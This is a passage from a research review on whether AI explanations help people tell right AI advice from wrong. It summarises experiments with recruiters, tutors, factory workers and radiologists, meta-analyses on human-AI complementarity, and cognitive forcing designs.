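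| Tutors, tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | 79.4% → 84.4% | 34.0% → 25.0% |

In every row, people who saw an explanation followed more of the right advice and caught fewer errors. The evidence that they caught fewer errors is strongest in the tutoring experiment, where written reasons significantly increased overreliance across the two groups. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message did not significantly affect adherence or override. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and no group reached the 80% that GPT-4 would have scored alone.

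The results for the factual questions look slightly better. Explanations made people agree with right answers 11 points more often and with wrong answers 4.6 points more often, so joint accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. The smaller increase for wrong answers could mean that the explanations helped people a little to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it could reflect that people already accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left less room for an increase. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

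### What people mistake for a sign of correctness

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations of wrong answers convinced people because they seemed just as good as explanations of right answers. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. It also made people more confident in their final answer, whether the response was right or wrong.

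Participants were also less curious when the answer came with an explanation. After each response, they could write down a question they would like to ask next. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% did so without an explanation, but only 27.6% did with one. The drop was about as large when the answer was right. An operator who has no more questions is unlikely to discover that the advice is wrong, so the drop in questions may be as harmful as the added confidence.

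Some people also believe that an AI's explanation describes how it found its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched a small group of people use ChatGPT and interviewed them. Nine participants thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses listed steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea, and one of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". In the main experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write a paragraph defending whichever answer they gave it, so the paragraph couldn't have revealed how Theta arrived at that answer.

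Apparent agreement between parts of a system can also mislead people. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues selected cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data agreed. The advice was therefore no more likely to be right when the two verdicts agreed than when they differed.

Participants still treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation. For cars on which the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, and people rejected wrong advice 46.2% of the time without them and 46.7% with them. The researchers had expected visible disagreement to serve as a warning.

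The researchers randomly assigned who saw the separate verdicts, so the display probably caused the difference. The size of the fall in overrides is less certain, because it is based on eight cars for which the verdicts agreed and the advice was wrong. The participants' trust in the agreement was understandable, because agreement between two sources is often good evidence, and nobody told them that it wasn't in this case or whether their decisions had been right. But the two verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. If the recruiter's system gave an applicant low scores for his CV and his cover letter, she might count these as two reasons to reject him even if both scores came from the same bias.

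Older studies describe other ways explanations can mislead. Chen and colleagues summarise work on decisions about images, in which misleading pictures were often more persuasive than misleading text, and the two together were worse still. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing how a model had reached its prediction made people less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning and neglected the case.

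### Whether people read explanations at all

People can't use an explanation to spot an error if they don't read it, and Spillner and colleagues found by accident that many don't. They asked people to predict which university students would drop out, using real records from Portugal and AI advice that was right for 11 of 15 students. To identify participants who weren't taking the task seriously, in one round they hid an instruction in an explanation, telling participants to choose the opposite of what the AI suggested. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

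These participants weren't simply careless. Across the study, people answered 65.5% of the cases correctly on their own and 72.3% after seeing the advice. Those who made their final decision in less than two seconds were at least as accurate as those who took longer. The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people seem to have seen no reason to read an argument for an answer they already believed.

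Consistent with this, people took only about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that people pay least attention to the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake. For example, a recruiter who shares her system's bias against employment gaps would rarely study the explanation that reveals it.

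When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The format of the explanation strongly affected how often they switched. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both showed the same sort of feature attribution. Coloured highlights had no clear effect.

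The written explanations worked especially badly for people who had no experience with AI. These people switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between right and wrong advice. People with experience switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases, respectively.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the used-car experiment. Spillner and colleagues decided on this analysis only after seeing surprising results. The written explanations and bar charts were also part of a later round with a different model, so the explanation wasn't the only thing that changed. And people who have used AI before may differ from others in age, education or other ways, so experience may not be what made them more careful.

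Explanations may also make little difference when people look closely at a case. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims of the kind that professional fact-checkers investigate. A language model gave a verdict and a level of certainty for each claim, and half of its verdicts were right. Everyone saw these. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another also saw what had made the model more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

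Participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it much more often when it was right, but the type of explanation made no significant difference in either case. Both groups that received real explanations reported using them, so the lack of a difference isn't because people ignored them. They also reported using explanations more often when the verdict was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

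The documents probably mattered more. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In early tests, people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. As Guo and colleagues argued, an explanation can add little if people already get the same information elsewhere.

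The study had about 70 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Its measure of reliance is also unusual. Someone who chooses to do more research hasn't necessarily noticed an error, and doing more research may be reasonable even if the verdict is right, so the result is hard to compare directly with how often people overrode wrong advice in the other experiments.

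### When people did reject more wrong advice

The book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues are one of a few exceptions to the general pattern. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights supporting its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. With beer reviews, the same kind of highlights made people less accurate.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes explain the difference. Most of its errors on book reviews were in cases that people found easy on their own, and participants learned after every review whether their answer had been right, so they could see that the AI was making obvious mistakes. Of the book-review participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the logic questions. This explanation is plausible,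 but the researchers didn't randomly vary how obvious the errors were, and the book and beer reviews may have differed in other ways.

Explanations are supposed to make people cautious when the AI's reasoning is poor, but few people in that experiment described using them to check the AI. In a sample of about 400 comments, 17 participants mentioned checking its reasoning, and 29 said that they used the explanation to get through the text faster. One of the 17 wrote that they had become cautious because the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times".

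Contradictions in an explanation may also lead people to doubt the answer. Kim and colleagues noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Participants accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when its explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it didn't.

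The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, and they occurred in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. Even if the contradictions caused all of it, their effect was limited. More than two thirds of the people who saw a self-contradictory explanation still accepted the wrong answer, which is roughly the same as the acceptance rate for wrong answers with no explanation (about 73%). These contradictions were also easy to spot, because they appeared in short texts about everyday facts. An operator would find it much harder to notice one in several pages of technical argument.

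Links to sources had a more useful effect. Kim and colleagues tested them in a randomised comparison, adding three links to some of Theta's responses. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
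| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without an explanation, links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With both links and an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than with links alone, but fewer than with an explanation alone. Joint accuracy was highest with links alone, but only because Theta was so often wrong. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, joint accuracy would have been slightly higher with both links and an explanation than with links alone.

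Unlike most explanations, the links lead to information that is independent of the system's own argument, such as a page of population figures. People can use it to verify Theta's answer, which Fok and Weld think an explanation has to allow. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

However, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly in 37.0% of the cases in which they clicked and 24.2% of those in which they didn't. This difference may overstate the benefit of clicking, because people who chose to click may have been more careful or already suspicious. In the fact-checking study, nearly everyone opened the documents, possibly because the text appeared in the same window or because the researchers asked people to imagine that they were responsible for releasing the assessments.

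In the successful cases, as in the mazes, people could recognise the error without expert knowledge, whether it was a path through a wall, a sum that didn't add up or a page that gave a different answer. The explanations of car prices and of the recruiter's rankings gave people no similar way to spot an error.

### Tutors and recruiters

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, trained tutors caught more errors than the public. When they saw only GPT-4's verdict, the tutors rejected 34.0% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 24.5% for the public, but they also rejected 20.6% of its right verdicts, compared with 13.4%.

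Since GPT-4 was right four times out of five, this scepticism lost the tutors more correct answers than it gained them. Averaged over all the displays, they were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the public. Written reasons made the tutors behave more like the public, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in either kind of mistake. But the reasons also made the tutors worse at catching GPT-4's errors, and their corrective override fell by nine points.

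Without AI, the tutors were no better than the public at judging praise (69.6% compared with 71.4%), so they may not have been experts at this task in any useful sense. The researchers had also given everyone a short lesson on effective praise beforehand. The tutors' scepticism therefore may not show that experts trust themselves too much. The researchers could not assign people at random to be tutors, and the tutors were younger than the public (22 years old on average, compared with 39), so something other than professional training may explain their scepticism.

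Tutors also took longer when they saw explanations. They spent about 6 seconds on a case with only the verdict and 10 seconds when they also saw written reasons, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The extra time is minor for one case but would matter to an operator with hundreds.

Mishra and colleagues cite research on doctors that also suggests expertise matters. In medical imaging, more detailed AI output helped less experienced clinicians most. Another study found that physicians who didn't specialize in reading X-rays benefited from explained advice when it was correct.

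The best-known experiment on recruiters is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). It did not include explanations, but it examined whether people keep paying attention, which every explanation depends on. Dell'Acqua's theory is that a better AI gives people less reason to pay attention, which can make their decisions worse. Suppose a careful review always reveals the right decision, but a recruiter does one only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she reviews every application and makes no mistakes. With one that is right 85% of the time, she reviews none, and 15% of her decisions are wrong.

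Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and select candidates with good mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew how good each candidate was. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on twelve applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI, before the 32 that counted. The figures below are estimates adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

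| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The evidence is thin for the study's famous finding that recruiters made worse decisions with the better of the two imperfect AIs. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

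The difference in effort is much clearer. Recruiters spent about eleven seconds longer on each application with the 75% accurate AI than with the 85% accurate one. But those with the better AI spent about as long as those who had no AI at all, so the weaker AI may have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them put in less effort. Buijsman (2026) uses the study in *Accuracy is not all you need!* to argue that an accurate AI doesn't guarantee good outcomes, and writes that recruiters with the better AI also made fewer clicks, but that difference was small and not statistically significant.

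Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI could have been right 85% of the time by always following it, but they were right only about 74% of the time. On this view, they followed the AI too little. Both readings can be true, since a recruiter may spend little time on an application and still reject good advice. However, rejecting right advice reduced joint accuracy more than following wrong advice did.

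Collins also points out that the two groups received different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the better AI were told that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and those with the weaker one that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording might have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy did. An older experiment that Buijsman describes gives some support to this idea. People agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters had also practised with their AI and seen some of its mistakes, so they didn't have to rely on the description alone.

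Experienced recruiters seem to have behaved rather like the tutors. The 75% accurate AI improved the decisions of recruiters who reported a lot of experience by about 3 points and hardly improved the others'. With the perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained about 11 points and the others about 17. Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced people are more likely to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is usually right. He couldn't randomise experience, though, and the differences between these subgroups are uncertain. Recruiters given the perfect AI were told that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, but as a whole they still rejected about one in seven of them.

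## Whether explanations improve joint performance across studies

Most experiments on explained advice use a single task and a few hundred people, so a striking result may be due to the task or to chance. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect. Experiments score performance in different ways, so researchers convert each result to a *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For example, if the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means one group scored five points higher on average.

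Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found 393 articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* but could use only nine. People given explained advice did much better than people given no advice (effect size 0.59), but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The difference between explained and unexplained advice was only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

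That interval includes both a slight harm and a useful benefit. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated a much wider range, from −0.59 to 0.74, for the true effects that other studies might have. Adding explanations to a company's system could therefore have made its staff's decisions clearly better or clearly worse.

### Comparison with the better of human and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested for complementarity, which means that people and AI together outperform either one alone. They collected 370 effect sizes from 74 papers, all of which reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (−0.23).

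Explanations did not significantly change either result, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to study these features less. Their evidence on explanations is fairly indirect, because they compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and the two sets also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Those differences could easily hide a small benefit.

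Performance did depend on who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People were right about 55% of hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

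Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the AI's accuracy probably matters too, because a more accurate AI makes fewer errors for people to fix and gives more correct advice for them to reject.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026, the agents had included 420 papers. The pattern was much the same, although few of the papers had appeared in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came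 from experiments that had tested the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments that provided explanations than in those that did not (p = 0.002). However, they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that these features overlap. Researchers who provide explanations may also use better systems or recruit more motivated people. Pooling experiments that gave people the same advice with or without an explanation is a better way to measure what the explanation itself contributes.

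### The added effect of an explanation

Haag did this with 27 articles, three times as many as were available in 2022. He included only experiments in which some people worked with explanations and others without, because someone who does both may simply improve with practice. All the tasks were classification tasks, and he measured performance as the share of correct decisions.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
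|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice vs no advice | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice vs no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained vs unexplained advice | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained vs unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Human with AI vs better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
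| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Human with AI vs better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The effect of 0.09 standard deviations is statistically significant and comes from about 7,700 participants. But if individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the effect is less than one extra correct decision in a hundred. Most of the benefit of explained advice seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

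The two meta-analyses also defined explained advice differently. Some of the explanations that Schemmer and colleagues counted were only displays of the AI's confidence, whereas Haag counted advice with a confidence score as unexplained. Their estimates were still nearly the same.

Even the overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. Researchers often didn't say how they had assigned people to groups, or they excluded participants after assigning them. The difference between explained and unexplained advice was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

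The result for the low-risk studies isn't significant, but its interval, −0.04 to 0.14, is good evidence against a large average benefit. The nine articles from 2022 couldn't have provided this evidence.

The results by type of explanation were:

| Type of explanation | Standardised difference from unexplained advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
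| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution had a significant effect, but it may not work better than the other types of explanation. The intervals overlap a lot, and the differences between types were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that the match between explanation and task matters more than the type. For instance, people given a counterfactual explanation have to imagine a different case, which may help them explore a problem but isn't much use when they have to classify something quickly.

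Explanations can change people's behaviour even when the average effect in these meta-analyses is near zero. The meta-analyses pool accuracy, which can rise slightly while people catch fewer errors, as it did for the recruiter when her company added explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. The small positive average is therefore compatible with the used-car and tutoring experiments, where explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI.

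### Whether people can learn from their mistakes

These averages may be low partly because participants had little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis were run. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants that feedback.

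Feedback could help people learn from explanations when to trust the system. If the recruiter learned after each decision whether the applicant was suitable, she might notice that the system is often wrong when it cites an employment gap and usually right when it cites a missing qualification. She could then use the explanation in each new case to judge how far to trust the system. Without feedback, she can only guess whether an explanation that looks odd to her is a sign of error.

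In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better than either alone (0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the comparison is between different experiments with different tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time and got a similar pattern, but they call their results "by no means definitive".

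A person and an AI can also do well together with explanations and feedback even if the explanations didn't help. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, which gave feedback after every review, people who saw highlighted words did better than the AI alone, but so did people who saw no highlights. An experiment that randomly varied both explanations and feedback could show whether combining them helps.

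Even if explanations improve joint performance, many operators couldn't benefit. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. A recruiter may wait a year to learn whether someone she hired was a good choice, and she never finds out how the people she rejected would have done.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from two experiments with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a defect. In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked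 for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without similar heatmaps.

Most of the boards had no faults and most of the X-rays showed no lesion, so someone who approved everything would have scored well on ordinary accuracy. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on problem cases and accuracy on normal ones.

| | Correct adherence | Corrective override | Defects or lesions found | Balanced accuracy |
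|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Factory AI alone | – | – | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| X-ray AI alone | – | – | 71.4% | 82.2% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers both follow correct advice more often and reject wrong advice more often, as explanations are supposed to, and the workers took no longer to decide. The radiologists also became more accurate. They followed correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often, as people did in most of the experiments with the public.

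The AI's scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so the override rates depend on very few cases. The scores also imply that ordinary accuracy in the factory rose from about 93.3% to 98.6%. About 5.0 of those 5.2 points came from workers accepting correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. Even in this successful case, catching more of the AI's errors added only about 0.3 points, because there were so few to catch.

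The heatmaps worked so well in the factory because workers could check in seconds whether the AI was right about a defect, much as people could check a path through a maze. A missing or faulty component is in a particular place, the heatmap showed workers where to look, and they had a photograph of a faultless board for comparison. An X-ray heatmap also shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion, which is the difficult part of the task.

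Expertise seems to matter less than the task. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with members of the public, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. Studies of other medical specialists have found smaller gains than in the factory. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them got worse. The same dermatologists worked with and without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, though the last increase was not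 statistically significant.

Neither experiment by Senoner and colleagues can establish complementarity, because no participants worked without AI. Comparisons with the AI alone also depend on the measure. Radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, but their ordinary accuracy was about 79%, compared with 90% for the AI. They found many more lesions than the AI but also raised many more false alarms. Since missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a hospital might reasonably prefer the radiologists.

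### A formal condition for complementarity

In October 2026, researchers worked out when a person and an AI can do better together than either could alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider a person who answers a two-option question, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. In the simplest version, the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Only disagreements can then change the result, and they can turn out in four ways:

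| | Person keeps her own answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Person was right** | K₁: right decision | S₀: wrong decision |
| **AI was right** | K₀: wrong decision | S₁: right decision |

If each symbol stands for the share of all cases that turn out that way, then

joint accuracy − AI accuracy = K₁ − K₀

joint accuracy − human accuracy = S₁ − S₀

The pair does better than the AI if the person is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer over the AI's, and better than the person alone if she is right more often than wrong when she switches to the AI's. Complementarity requires both. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a pair that does better than the AI also does better than the person, so complementarity depends only on whether she keeps her own answer in the right cases. As in the scoring formula, she must correct more errors than she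 introduces.

An explanation can therefore produce complementarity only by improving these choices. If it persuades her to switch more often regardless of who is right, it lowers K₁ along with K₀. Joint accuracy may then move closer to the AI's accuracy without exceeding it.

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical datasets in which doctors had made a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's answer. Three showed complementarity, with gains of one to nine percentage points over either the doctors or the AI alone, whichever was better. In all three, the doctors on their own had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate, and the doctors who used it did worse than the AI alone.

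The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in the four unsuccessful datasets lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. These doctors kept their answer 85–91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 16–41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the largest successful dataset, doctors who assessed video clips of colorectal lesions kept their right answers less often (64%), but switched to the AI's correct answer 77% of the time when they were wrong.

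### Very accurate systems

Suppose a system is correct on 980 of 1,000 applicants and the recruiter catches 40% of its errors. She corrects eight of the 20 errors, so she can reject at most eight of the 980 correct recommendations before her accuracy falls below the system's. She must therefore accept about 99.2% of the correct recommendations. Even if she caught every error, she would have to accept about 98%.

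Few people in these experiments came close to such figures, though the factory is one exception. The AI there judged 97.5% of the boards correctly. To match its accuracy, workers who saw heatmaps needed to accept about 97.5% of its correct advice, and they accepted 98.6%. Workers without heatmaps caught slightly fewer of its errors, so they needed to accept about 97.8%, but they accepted only 93.5%.

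If average accuracy were all that mattered, a company with a very accurate system would usually do best to remove the operator, or to give her explanations that persuade her to agree. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare errors that do great harm. If following wrong advice were ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the recruiter who caught eight errors could reject up to 80 right recommendations before doing more harm than good, so she would need to accept only about 92% of the right advice. For such a system, the corrective override rate is a better measure of an explanation's value than overall accuracy.

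### What the pooled studies leave out

Haag included only decisions that were either right or wrong, and about 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with help from a language model did about 10% better than the better of the two alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, outperformed the model alone, and that working with AI helped people even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. Both results suggest that the usual failure to achieve complementarity can be avoided, but neither isolates the effect of explanations.

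Many participants were also laypeople with no stake in the task. Senoner and colleagues criticise earlier research for relying on such participants or on oversimplified tasks. A session of 30 cases can't show what happens after months of use, when an operator may have learned the system's weaknesses or stopped reading its explanations. The technology has also changed. The 2024 meta-analysis covers papers published up to June 2023, and most of the explanations in Haag's studies came from post hoc methods rather than from a language model that an operator could question.

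There is much less evidence from systems in everyday use. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of AI for scans at the bedside or in local clinics, examined 20 studies. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, and in three only the developers used them. Two showed explanations to health workers, but no study tested whether the workers understood them or made different decisions because of them. The review covers only one field, so other fields may have better evidence.

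The Siemens experiment is closer to real work than most. The participants were experienced employees who inspected real products at their own factory for their normal pay. But they knew they were in an experiment, and it lasted 35 minutes at most. Fourteen per cent of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see. On an ordinary shift, when almost every board is faultless and the AI is almost always right, they might look at the heatmaps less carefully.

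## Designs that try to make explanations catch more errors

The factory heatmaps worked because workers looked at them and could check what they showed. Researchers have tried changing the process around the explanation for cases where people don't look or can't check. Some designs require the operator to do something before accepting the advice. Others replace the recommendation with evidence, or tell her when to be suspicious. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

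### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes pause or work through a checklist before settling on a diagnosis, so that they don't just accept the first answer that comes to mind. Researchers call such a step a *cognitive forcing function*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely analyse individual explanations and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

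In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

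| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But people with no AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong, so most of the harm from wrong advice remained.

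Forcing also failed to improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when its advice was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw it at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This rough calculation suggests that people lost nearly as many right answers by doubting good advice as they gained by doubting bad advice.

The benefit also depended on whether people enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, those who do got the complete decision right (both the ingredient and its replacement) 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without. For everyone else, the increase from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

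Later studies are less encouraging. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the most common forcing design, in which people decide before they see the advice. In the study, 300 people predicted which students would drop out of university. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half gave their own answer first. Deciding first increased overreliance in this task.

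This design gives people no reason to reconsider a mistake that the AI also makes. In Spillner and colleagues' earlier study of the same task, people whose first answer matched the AI's changed it in only 0.68% of cases.

When a person and an AI disagree, having already answered can make the person resist good advice as well as bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they adopted the AI's, even after adjusting for whether each answer was right. The analysis was small and exploratory. Its result fits a study of veterinary radiologists, described by Spillner and colleagues, in which those who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

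*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that tested three other forcing designs with 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. These designs also did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike demanding mental work.

Cognitive forcing can also take the form of a question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and the drafts that followed from them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and some had to do both. The rest had no extra questions.

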